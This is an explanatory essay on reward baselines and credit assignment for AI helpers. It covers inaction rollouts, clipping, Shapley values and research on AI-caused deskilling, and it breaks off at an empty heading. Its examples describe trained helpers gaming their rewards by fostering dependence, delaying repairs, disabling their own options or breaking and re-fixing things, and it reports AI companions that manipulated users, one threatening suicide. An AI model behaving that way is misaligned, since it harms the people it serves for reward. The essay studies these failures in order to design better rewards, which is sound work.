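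In the lifeguard's case too, freezing the second lifeguard gives a sensible answer about whether the first one saved Bob, but a poor one about where she should have gone. Suppose the second lifeguard would have reached Bob nine times out of ten, and another swimmer is drowning with nobody else nearby. The frozen baseline gives the first lifeguard one life's credit for rescuing either swimmer, so her score is the same either way. The replacement baseline gives her a tenth of a life for Bob and a whole life for the other swimmer. If she goes to the other swimmer, 1.9 people survive on average, compared with one if she goes to Bob.

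## Whether the helper's own past conduct may move the baseline

A helper that looks after someone for months changes how well that person would cope without it. If it has done all their paperwork for a year, they will probably be worse at doing it alone than they used to be. The designer then has to decide whether to set b at how well the person would manage alone now or how well they would be managing if the helper had never come.

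One possible baseline is how well the person would manage without help now. It fits the choice the helper faces today, and the designer can check it by letting the person try alone. But it leaves out any damage the helper did earlier, and it rewards the helper for making up for that damage. A baseline set at the start includes the damage, but it gets harder to estimate every month, until nobody can know much about how the person would have been living without the helper.

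### Doing the accounts or teaching them

Omar runs a small shop and keeps its accounts himself. Without help, his welfare would be 6 in each of two periods. The helper can do one of two things:

- It does the accounts for him in both periods. His welfare is 8 each time, but his skill lapses during the first period. If he had to manage alone in the second, he would reach only 2.
- It teaches him in the first period and then leaves him to it. The lessons take up time, so his welfare is 7 at first, but in the second period he reaches 10 without any help.

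Teaching is better for Omar, giving him 17 points compared with 16 if the helper does the accounts. A helper rewarded under initial inaction would choose to teach. Under that baseline, b is 6 in both periods whatever the helper does, so the credit is 17 − 12 = 5 for teaching and 16 − 12 = 4 for doing the accounts. The starting-state baseline and a reward with no baseline also favour teaching by one point.

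The stepwise inaction baseline, applied only to the current period, gives a different answer. If the helper does the accounts, it earns 8 − 6 = 2 in the first period and 8 − 2 = 6 in the second, a total of 8. If it teaches, it earns 7 − 6 = 1 in the first period and nothing in the second, because Omar would reach 10 without its help in that period, so its total is 1. The helper therefore learns to do the accounts.

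Four of those 8 points come from Omar's lost skill, which has lowered his unaided welfare in the second period from 6 to 2. This is a manufactured need: the helper has caused it or allowed it to grow, and then earns reward by meeting it. The helper doesn't have to intend this, since the behaviour that earns the most reward under this baseline happens to leave Omar dependent.

### Counting all the welfare that remains

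Inaction rollouts can correct this if they cover everything still to come. Write U_t for the total welfare Omar would have from period t onward if the helper did nothing from then on, given whatever it did before. The reward for period t is

R_t = (W_t + U_{t+1}) − U_t

The part in brackets is what Omar gets if the helper acts in this period and then stops. The last term is what he gets if it stops before acting. Adding up the two periods gives

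R_1 + R_2 = (W_1 + U_2 − U_1) + (W_2 + U_3 − U_2) = W_1 + W_2 − U_1 + U_3

U_2 is the term that depends on whether Omar's skill lapsed, and it cancels because it appears once with a plus and once with a minus. U_3 is zero if the calculation ends after the second period. For any number of periods T, the sum collapses in the same way:

R_1 + … + R_T = (W_1 + … + W_T) − U_1

This sum telescopes. U_1 is Omar's total welfare if the helper never acts, which is 12 here, so the stepwise baseline with complete rollouts gives the same total as initial inaction and leads to the same best policy.

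| Reward | Do the accounts | Teach |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 8 + 8 = 16 | 7 + 10 = 17 |
| Initial inaction | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Stepwise, current period only | 2 + 6 = 8 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Stepwise, complete rollouts | −2 + 6 = 4 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Stepwise, complete rollouts, clipped each period | 0 + 6 = 6 | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The rollouts do make the reward for teaching arrive sooner. Under initial inaction, the helper's first-period reward is 2 for doing the accounts and 1 for teaching, so it only discovers the value of teaching later. With rollouts, the first-period rewards are −2 for the accounts and 5 for teaching, because the forecast already includes the lapse. Even a helper that maximized only its next reward would teach.

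Clipping each period's reward at zero brings the problem back. The −2 for letting Omar's skill lapse becomes 0 while the 6 for making up for it stays, so doing the accounts scores 6 and the alternative scores 5. A designer who wants to ignore losses should at least clip only the final total, which leaves the scores at 4 and 5.

A wrong forecast doesn't change the best policy, provided the designer uses the same figure in both periods. If the designer assumes that Omar will keep his skill and sets U_2 to 6, doing the accounts earns 8 + 6 − 12 = 2 in the first period and 8 − 6 = 2 in the second, which still makes 4. But correcting the forecast between periods causes a problem. Suppose the designer uses 6 at the end of the first period, then tests Omar, finds that he can only manage 2, and uses 2 as the baseline for the second. The helper earns 2 and then 6, the same 8 points as before. To avoid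 this, the designer has to subtract from the helper's reward the 4 points by which the first forecast was too high.

A reward with the same structure has worked in training, though for a very different purpose. Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023), in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated road users to provoke crashes with a self-driving car and so expose its weaknesses. They added to each agent's shared reward a scaled version of

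α × U(next state) − U(current state)

U is the reward the other agents would collect if this agent vanished from that moment on, and α is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run, the added terms sum to one amount that the agent cannot influence. Simulating every possible absence to the end of the run would take too much computation, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate U. In their driving simulator, agents with this reward were considerably better at causing crashes than agents with only a shared or an individual reward. This is some evidence that agents can learn from this form of reward in practice, but the experiment did not include anyone who could lose a skill.

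Discounting also limits how much the choice of baseline can help Omar. With a discount factor α, doing the accounts is worth 8 + 8α and teaching is worth 7 + 10α, so teaching is better only if α is above one half. A helper with a lower α would do the accounts, whether it used the initial-inaction baseline or no baseline, because it gives too little weight to Omar's second period.

A designer can also end the calculation too soon. If Omar has a third period on his own after the helper leaves, he gets 8 + 8 + 2 = 18 when the helper did the accounts, the same as he would have got in three periods without help. Teaching gives him 7 + 10 + 10 = 27. The credits are then 0 and 9 instead of 4 and 5, so a designer who stops counting when the helper's contract ends will miss most of the difference between doing the accounts and teaching.

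### Neglect and repeated payment

A helper can also create a need by waiting. Suppose Ana's boiler will fail next month unless someone services it. Her welfare this month is 8 whether or not the helper acts. Her welfare next month is 8 if the helper services the boiler now, 7 if the helper waits and repairs it after a few cold days, and 5 if the helper never does anything.

| Reward | Service it now | Repair it later |
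|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 16 | 15 |
| Stepwise, current month only | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Stepwise, complete rollouts | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The one-month comparison never rewards prevention, because servicing the boiler makes no difference this month, and by next month the working boiler is part of the baseline. Comparing complete rollouts rewards the service immediately. Clipping causes no problem here, because waiting doesn't count as a loss when the baseline is doing nothing. Clipping each period does hide damage that the helper causes by acting, as it did with Omar, but complete rollouts still score neglect below servicing the boiler.

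Similar problems arise when the baseline restarts after each payment. In research on side effects, restarting can stop the offsetting in the vase test. If the inaction baseline restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward, the new baseline contains a safe vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. This works when task rewards are rare. But if a helper is paid at the end of every period, its baseline also restarts every period, which turns initial inaction back into the stepwise baseline and gives Omar's helper 8 points for making him dependent. The proposal therefore needs inaction rollouts at each restart, so that the payment made before the restart already includes the forecast damage.

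Restarting the baseline can even reward a helper repeatedly for the same repair. Suppose a working heater adds 3 to Ana's welfare, and the helper mends it, breaks it and mends it again. Each repair earns 3. With the signed difference, the breakage loses 3, so breaking and mending the heater again gains nothing. With the clipped benefit, the breakage scores 0, so the helper gains 3 each time it repeats this. The signed difference has the same flaw if the designer measures the new baseline when the next job begins instead of when the last one ended, because no score then includes a breakage between jobs.

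### Harm that arrives later

Suppose a helper knocks a vase out of a high window. The vase is still intact while it falls, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing at that moment wouldn't save it. Under a stepwise baseline without rollouts, the breakage therefore never counts against the helper. With rollouts, it counts against the helper when the vase leaves the window.

But penalizing the helper early can remove its reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a driving agent has to accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps moving by default. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout predicts the collision as soon as the agent sets off, so the agent receives a side-effect penalty then, whether or not it later brakes. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so running the light adds no further penalty. If the penalty applies to any change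 from the default, braking is worse for the agent than carrying on.

The signed difference avoids this. If we give the pedestrian's survival a value of 10 and use complete rollouts, the totals are:

| Score | Never set off | Set off and brake | Set off and run the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on any change | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Penalty on losses only | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Signed difference | 0 | 0 | −10 |
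| Clipped benefit | 0 | 10 | 0 |

With the signed difference, the agent loses 10 for setting off toward the pedestrian and regains it by braking. The clipped benefit ignores the danger the agent created and rewards the rescue, so the agent would learn to drive at people and then brake. Krakovna's open front door is a smaller-scale example. Opening the door lowers the forecast because a stranger might walk in, and closing it raises the forecast again, so the signed difference gives the agent a reason to shut it on the way out.

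For side-effect penalties, the proposed remedy is to return to the initial inaction baseline, where the agent has done nothing since the start. There the car is still parked and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has to brake to match it. The task reward then has to protect the results the designer wants, such as the rescued vase. The penalty also now depends on how much time has passed since the start, while most learning algorithms expect a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The designer could instead compare a forecast of the agent's whole policy with a forecast of doing nothing, once, at the start. That needs a model of everything the agent might do. Inaction rollouts only need a model of what happens when the agent stops, which is easier to build for someone like Omar.

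### Changing what "doing nothing" would lead to

Omar pays his rent by standing order. The helper cancels the order and pays the rent for him each month, on time. Omar is no better or worse off, but if the helper did nothing one month, he would miss his rent. If missing it would leave him 3 points worse off, a stepwise baseline without rollouts gives the helper 3 points a month, or 30 over ten months, for a service Omar already had. With complete rollouts, the helper gets −30 points for cancelling the order, and the ten payments bring its total back to zero.

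The helper might never skip a payment. It has changed only what would happen if it did, but the reward depends on that. A small gridworld from the debate about side effects shows a related problem. A robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button and loses some whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. The short route to the blue button takes eight steps but passes near the red one, while the route that avoids most of the penalty takes 46. If the robot can disable its own ability to move south, toward the red button, it incurs one penalty for doing so and then takes the short route without any more, since it doesn't need to move south anyway. The same trick also lowers penalties measured from the starting state or from initial inaction, because the penalty depends on what the robot could do and not only on what it does.

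An agent is inconsistent over time if it would give something up now to restrict its own later choices. This is usually a defect, because others can charge the agent for things it would not want if its preferences were stable. It is less clear whether the gridworld robot is inconsistent in this way. If disabling a move counts as an ordinary action within the environment, the robot has one steady reward function that happens to reward being disabled. The designer has the same problem either way, because the robot still gains by changing the comparison.

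Clipping a helping reward can cause a real reversal of preferences. In the earlier example, the helper chooses between a safe 6 and an even chance of 10 or 0. On Monday the beneficiary would reach only 1 without help, so a clipped helper expects 5 from the safe act and 4.5 from the gamble. By Friday the beneficiary has recovered enough to reach 5 alone. If the baseline moves with them, the safe act is worth 1 and the gamble 2.5, so the helper prefers the gamble. On Monday the helper would therefore give up as much as half a point to stop itself gambling on Friday. Under the signed difference, the safe act stays one point ahead on both days, so the helper has no reason to restrict its later choice.

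### When the baseline should start again

With the signed difference, a fixed baseline still gives a helper that has done damage a reason to repair it. Once Omar's skill has lapsed, helping him in the second period earns 8 − 6 = 2 under the initial-inaction baseline of 6, and leaving him alone earns 2 − 6 = −4. Helping is 6 points better, just as it is when the baseline is 2. Clipping is again the exception. If the helper could only bring him back to 5, which is still below the baseline, it would earn zero whether it helped or not.

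The case for restarting the baseline is much stronger when a different helper takes over. Suppose an earlier helper left Omar at 2, and a new one can raise him to 5. If the baseline is the 6 he would have had with no helper at all, the new helper earns −1. If it can decline the job and earn 0, it will avoid people whom other helpers have harmed. It will take the job if the baseline restarts at the 2 it inherited, because it then earns 3. A company could abuse this by replacing its helper with a new version each year and collecting the rewards of both. The designer should therefore restart the baseline only when the reward goes to someone who gained nothing from the earlier damage.

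The difficulty of estimating a baseline that runs from the start is a weaker objection than it first appears. After five years without the helper, Omar might have hired an accountant or sold the shop, so any figure for his welfare would be a guess. But if the helper serves only Omar and can't refuse, the guess cancels when the helper's possible actions are compared. An old forecast does leave more luck in the reward. If a recession hits the shop in the fourth year, fresh rollouts will include it, but a forecast from the first year won't.

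These predictions come from small models. No published experiment seems to have trained helpers under several of these baselines and compared how dependent those they helped became. The closest tests are the side-effect gridworlds, which compared penalties and included no one who could learn or forget a skill.

Commercial chatbots can create needs in their users and then offer to meet them, as *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) shows. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Chen and Hiniker connect these designs to the companies' profit from users' investment in the relationship. Some participants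 had already posted publicly about their experiences, so the sample can't show how common such behaviour is. The study also didn't examine how companies trained the companions, so it can't identify the cause. Still, a designer who rewards continued demand for help should expect to encourage systems to create such needs.

### Whether help changes what people can do alone

Help can change how well people later cope alone, which makes the baselines differ more. The evidence of such a change is strongest for students who let a machine do their work.

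*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions across about fifty classrooms, covering roughly 15% of the semester's curriculum. Some students practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When students later worked without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this loss.

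In Omar's terms, a helper judged against what GPT Base users could now do alone would earn extra credit for the 17% they had lost. Unlike Omar's helper, which had to accept a lower score at first to teach, GPT Tutor did better than GPT Base even during practice. But GPT Tutor's students did not clearly end up better at working alone than the control group, so the experiment shows how a helper can avoid doing damage more than how it can build skill.

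*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is a much larger and longer study, using 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in a Chinese county. It compared how results changed after students started using AI with how they changed among students who never did. After six months, homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but monthly exam scores were 20% lower. The losses were concentrated among the four in five AI users who finished homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that AI was probably doing it for them. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores to them. Students chose when to start using AI and reported the date afterwards, so the estimates depend on both groups' results otherwise changing in the same way. If students who were already losing interest turned to AI, the estimates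 would include some decline that AI didn't cause.

Other experiments found no lasting loss, or even a gain. In Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. On a later test without AI, those who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Students who mainly asked AI for explanations kept their gains, but those who had it write for them lost their essay improvements once they had to work without it. The researchers assigned access at random, but students chose how to use it, so the two kinds of user may have differed beforehand. Contractor and Reyes also cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who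 learned a new programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on an unassisted test.

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, came closest to the two-period example. People played an Othello puzzle with or without an AI assistant and then played two similar puzzles alone. In the first puzzle, the 111 players with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for the 100 players without it. On the two later puzzles, the players who had used the assistant averaged 0.25 discs more than the others (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09), so one round of help had no reliable effect in either direction on unassisted play. They nevertheless rated their later unassisted success higher than the others did.

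The averages hid a pattern similar to the choice between doing and teaching. Players who asked for solutions more often tended to do better with the assistant (a correlation of 0.38) and worse without it (−0.22). Players who explained their own thinking more often did no better with the assistant but tended to do better later (0.36). Users also tended to do better alone if the assistant had described the position on the board, and worse if it had supplied the next move. These are correlations, and people who like to reason aloud may just be more engaged, but they suggest that scores during help can be a poor guide to how people do without it.

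There is less evidence about experienced professionals. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only one study that directly measured lost skill among clinicians. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study compared two successive three-month periods without random assignment, so the season or a change in the patients could account for some of the drop.

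Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such drop in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using similar software, while using it and after giving it up. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
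|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the software never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by then, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on some patients when their unaided work was measured. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after doctors stop using the software. If it does, a designer who tests people on their first day without help will set U too low for the rest of the forecast.

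Forecasts that end too early can have the opposite fault. In the Chinese study, the full drop in monthly exam scores appeared within six months, but the losses on the high school and college entrance exams took about two years to reach 24% and 18%. Under a six-month forecast, an AI that did students' homework would get credit for their better homework marks, but much of the damage to their entrance exam scores would not be counted.

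## How to credit several helpers who could replace one another

In most of the examples so far, Ben stays at home once the helper is with Ana. Suppose he comes over as well, and Ana reaches 9. She would have reached 8 with only Ben and 9 with only the helper, so the helper's credit is 1 and Ben's is 0. But together they raised her welfare from 5 to 9, so nobody gets credit for three of the four points she gained.

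This is overdetermination: each helper alone was enough to do most of the good, so removing either one changes little. Two reasonable principles conflict here:

- A helper should get credit only for what its own act changes.
- The credits of all the helpers should add up to the whole gain.

If a job needs everyone who takes part, the credits instead add up to more than the job's full value. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins because two of three judges vote for them. The victory needed the debater and both votes, so the debater and those two judges each get full credit for it.

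Anyone dividing a bonus among helpers needs credits that sum to the total. Training rewards less clearly need to, because the designer doesn't draw them from a fixed fund. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that the sum matters when agents learn directly from the credits, since any surplus otherwise goes to them arbitrarily. But a surplus is harmful only if it changes how a helper ranks its own options. A defence of the second principle therefore needs to show that helpers trained on it behave better.

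### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the second principle the "share-of-the-total view" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and tested it on two rescues. He thought that people who follow it will sometimes let others die.

In the first, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and raising the lift takes the weight of four people on a platform. Five people could go, but one of them could instead save ten other people without help, and the remaining four would still save the miners. If all five go, each one's share is 20 lives. Since 20 is more than 10, the share-of-the-total view implies that the fifth rescuer should join the other four, even though this saves no more miners and the ten other people die.

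A defender of shares could subtract from the newcomer's share whatever the newcomer takes from the others. Four rescuers would each have been credited with 25 lives. A fifth reduces each of their shares by five, or 20 in all, which cancels the fifth's own share of 20. The fifth's credit is then 0, so going elsewhere earns more credit.

In the second rescue, only four people can go, and the hundred will die unless all four do. One of the four could save fifty others instead. This rescuer's revised share is still 25 lives, which is less than fifty, so the rescuer leaves and fifty more people die than necessary. To get the right answer, the defender also has to count the 75 lives that the rescuer's arrival adds to the other three's shares.

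| Method | First rescue: join | First rescue: save 10 | Second rescue: join | Second rescue: save 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 20 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Minus what others lose | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Plus what others gain | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |

The last row gets both cases right, but each of the four rescuers in the second case now gets a credit of 100, so the credits total 400 for 100 lives saved. The two repairs have turned each person's share into the difference that their act makes. Parfit saw no problem with this, because each rescuer does save a hundred lives, with the help of the others.

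Measuring each person's contribution by the difference they made is awkward when two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have killed, because neither shooter made a difference. Parfit kept this measure for single acts but added a rule that an act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, or right because it belongs to a set that together help someone. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have changed the result by all acting differently. By this rule, the two shooters are together responsible for the death, and the helper and Ben are together responsible for most of what Ana gained.

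The rule doesn't determine how much credit each member gets, and sometimes it doesn't identify a single group. When four people are enough to save the miners but five stand on the platform, the miners would have died if any two had stayed away, so ten different pairs qualify as the smallest group. Parfit noted that such cases need a further rule.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is the standard way to make credits add up. Imagine that the helpers join one at a time, and credit each with what it adds on arrival. Then average over every order in which they could have joined:

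| Order | The helper adds | Ben adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper first | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 4 |
| Ben first | 9 − 8 = 1 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 4 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The credits add up to 4 because adding the helpers one at a time, in any order, takes the total from 5 to 9. The Shapley value also gives equal credit to interchangeable helpers and none to a helper who never adds anything. A helper's credit for two separate jobs taken together is the sum of the credits for each. The Shapley value is the only rule with all of these properties.

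A difference reward treats every helper as if it had joined last, so it needs only one comparison per helper. With n helpers, the Shapley value needs 2^(n−1) comparisons for each, or 524,288 when there are twenty. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains, researchers usually estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of joining orders.

Some methods named after Shapley values are much closer to a difference reward. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its credit for a team of AI agents as an approximation of the Shapley value. But each worker agent's credit is the result with its contribution minus the result with that contribution masked, with the other agents left as they were. If two workers each found the same necessary fact, both would get zero, which is the problem that Shapley values solve.

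People's ordinary judgements don't clearly support either the difference reward or the Shapley value. In Wu and Gerstenberg's shipbuilding experiments, replaceable villagers lost some credit but kept most of it. If someone else could certainly have done the job, a difference reward would give the villager nothing, and a Shapley value would fall from a third of the ship's value to a twelfth if the idle replacement counted as a player. Whether a contributor was critical seems to affect people's judgements, but less than it affects either formula. The comparison is loose because nobody asked participants to make their ratings add up to a fixed total.

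### A share can reward a wasted visit

Suppose again that the helper loses 2 points by visiting Ana, while Ben would lose none. With a replacement baseline, the helper stays home. But with the Shapley value, the helper gets 2.5 points of credit if both go. It still gains 0.5 after losing the 2 points, so it learns to join Ben, even though its visit lowers the total from 8 to 7. In general, the visit is worthwhile if the helper loses less than 1 point by going, but with the Shapley value it goes whenever it loses less than 2.5.

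Subtracting the cost from Ana's welfare before averaging doesn't change the result. The helper then adds 2 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, so the average is still 0.5.

There is a way to fix this, which is to score the helper's whole policy instead of its presence. The Shapley calculation already imagines the helper with Ben and without him, so the designer can ask what the helper would do in each case:

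| Policy | Adds without Ben | Adds with Ben | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always come | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Come only if Ben doesn't | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Never come | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is now to let Ben help Ana when he is available, and the helper earns a point for being ready to step in. The designer therefore has to know what the helper would have done if Ben had been away, and has to be willing to reward visits that never happen. A helper could earn the point by only appearing ready, so the designer would sometimes need to test whether it is ready.

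The score also depends on whom the designer counts as a helper. Suppose Ben stays at home because the helper is there:

| How the designer treats Ben | The helper's credit |
|---|---|
| Leaves him out because he did nothing | 4 |
| Counts him as a second helper | 2.5 |
| Takes it as given that he would have come | 1 |

A company could exploit this by registering two identical copies of its helper. With three players, the Shapley credits are 1.5 for each copy and 1 for Ben. The company's total rises from 2.5 to 3, although the second copy does nothing for Ana.

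### Shapley values in charity

The fullest argument for using Shapley values to decide whom to help comes from debates among charitable donors. Sempere's *Shapley values* (2019) gives several cases where difference credit seems too small. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so each gets a difference credit of zero but a Shapley value of one half. Similarly, if ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model and the first release does all the damage, none of them made a difference, but the Shapley value gives each a tenth of the blame.

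In Sempere's opening example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to give away. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both give to P, each gets a difference credit of 15, because P needs both gifts. If they fund Q and R, each gets 10. Sempere concludes that donors who maximize their difference credit will choose P, and the world will get 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley credits are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for Q and R, so donors who maximize those will fund Q and R.

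The conclusion changes if we ask what Alice should do given Bob's choice:

| Bob gives to | Alice gives to | Total good | Alice's difference | Alice's Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| P | Q | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| R | P | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| R | Q | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If Alice maximizes the difference, she chooses the action that produces the larger total, whatever Bob does. If she maximizes her Shapley credit and Bob has already sent his money to P, she gives to Q and does five fewer units of good than she could have. This is Parfit's second rescue with money in place of lives.

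Sempere is right that using the difference can lead to a bad result, but the cause is poor coordination. Once both donors have settled on P, neither can improve the outcome alone, so they stay there. Parfit described the same trap and thought people in it should ask whether their group could do better and, if so, try to persuade the others. Shapley credits get donors out of the trap without persuasion. In another of Sempere's examples, twenty people can either work on a joint project worth 100, which needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone. Each person's share of the joint project is only 5, less than the 10 they could produce alone, so everyone leaves and the total rises from 100 to 200. But if one person leaves and the other nineteen can't, the total falls from 100 to 10.

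The choice between the rules therefore depends on whether the other helpers are still deciding. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay in defence of Shapley values, accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's view that Shapley values apply while other agents' decisions are still "live". It adds that large funders rarely move last, because other donors notice what large funders support and adjust their own giving the next year, so decisions that seem settled this year will be live again.

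A reader of the essay replied with a case where Shapley values give the wrong answer even though every decision is still open. Three teams could each spend 2 trying to develop something worth 8, each with an independent 50% chance of success.

| Teams that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
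| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

One or two teams would be best. But if three teams try, each gets a Shapley credit of one third after costs, which is more than it would get by staying out, so all three try. A third team makes a difference of −1, so it would stay out if it knew that the other two were going ahead. Another reader objected that a team should compare its credit with what else the money could do, which might keep it out. That depends on the alternatives, and adding the third team lowers the net gain whatever they are. The teams could also agree on who tries, without using Shapley values. The essay's author eventually conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for these decisions, but maintained that funders often misjudge how others will respond.

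Another weakness, which Sempere acknowledges, is that the credits depend on how we group the participants. Suppose a state government vaccinates people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one agent, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten departments that are all necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, even though the vaccinations are the same.

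### What the 2026 Shapley method tested

Some training methods use Shapley values to share credit among several agents. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* instead divides the credit for an outcome among one agent's successive actions. It replays the agent's history in a simulator, replacing some of the actions with those of a baseline policy, and estimates each action's contribution from how the outcome changes.

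In one test, the agent's first choice led either to a branch where its last choice determined the reward or to one where a coin toss did. Most of the hundred steps had no effect. Without added noise, several older methods learned as well as the new one or better. With noise, the new method beat all of them because the noise was the same in the real and replayed histories, so it cancelled out.

In the other training test, the agent had to make the correct choice up to 25 times in a row, though it could stop early for a smaller, immediate reward. Only the new method learned reliably in chains longer than ten steps. However, every run began with a recording of one success. The new method also used 16 replays per attempt, so it needed fewer attempts than the other methods but not less simulation overall.

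The researchers also calculated credits for a 13-step route on which an agent picked up a key, unlocked a door and reached a goal. Every step earned a similar amount when the baseline was an agent acting at random, but the steps after the door earned almost nothing when the baseline was an agent that already knew how to walk toward the goal and ignored walls. Shapley credits add up to the outcome minus a baseline outcome, so the designer still has to choose the baseline.

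The paper proves that these credits don't change the agent's best policy, but this result doesn't carry over to Ana's case. A single agent collects the credits for all its actions, so it has no reason to raise one credit if doing so lowers the total. The helper and Ben each collect only their own credit, so the helper can gain 0.5 from a visit that lowers the total. The experiments didn't include separate helpers deciding whether to join, so they provide no evidence about that problem.

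### Waiting for someone else

Difference rewards can lead every helper to stay away when each expects another to act. Suppose any one of several identical helpers could raise Ana from 5 to 9, and each visit takes 1 point off the helper's reward. If the designer assumes for each helper that another would have come, every baseline is 9. Each helper then earns −1 for going and 0 for staying away, so nobody comes and Ana stays at 5. Each score would be right if the others really came, but the scores can't all be right at once.

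A baseline that uses the others' actual behaviour is better, but doesn't remove the problem. A helper now earns 3 if nobody else comes and −1 if someone does. One reader of *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* compared this kind of situation to a game of chicken. If the helpers can't communicate and all learn the same policy, they can settle where coming and staying away pay equally, which happens when

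4 × (chance that nobody else comes) = 1

| Number of helpers | Chance that each one comes | Chance that nobody comes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Ana is more likely to get no visit when ten helpers are available than when two are. Shapley credits would prevent this, but they would waste effort, because three helpers who all came would each earn 4/3, still more than the 1 they give up by going, so three would make a visit that needed one. A rota would waste less effort. So would letting the helpers see who has already set off, because a helper who knows nobody else is coming nets 3 by going.

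People hold back in groups too. In the bystander effect, a person is less likely to help someone when more witnesses are present. One explanation is that everyone feels less responsible, which resembles the helpers' problem. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, offer a different one, based on fear of embarrassment. In their model, each person has a chance r of disapproving of an offer of help, so with N witnesses the chance that at least one person disapproves is

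s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

This counts the person in need, who may also disapprove. A witness acts if 1 − s − s × x is above zero, where x is how bad embarrassment feels divided by how good approval feels. With r at 0.12 and x at 2, a witness would step in when there are three witnesses but not four, even though the model leaves out any expectation that someone else will help.

Ng and Clifton compared their model with 42 earlier studies. They note that the bystander effect shrinks or reverses when the danger is clear and the witnesses are competent to help, which is hard to explain if people are just leaving the job to others. The effect is therefore weak evidence that artificial helpers will wait for one another. A software agent has no embarrassment to avoid unless its reward includes something similar.

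The effect matters more for predicting what Ben would do. Suppose Ana has two neighbours, each with a 50% chance of coming if they thought they were the only one who could. Treating them as independent gives a 75% chance that someone comes, and the replacement baseline of 7.25 calculated earlier. If knowing about each other lowers each neighbour's chance to 30%, the chance that someone comes falls to 51% and the baseline falls to about 6.5. A designer who studied the neighbours separately would underestimate how much Ana needs the helper.

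### Racing to be first

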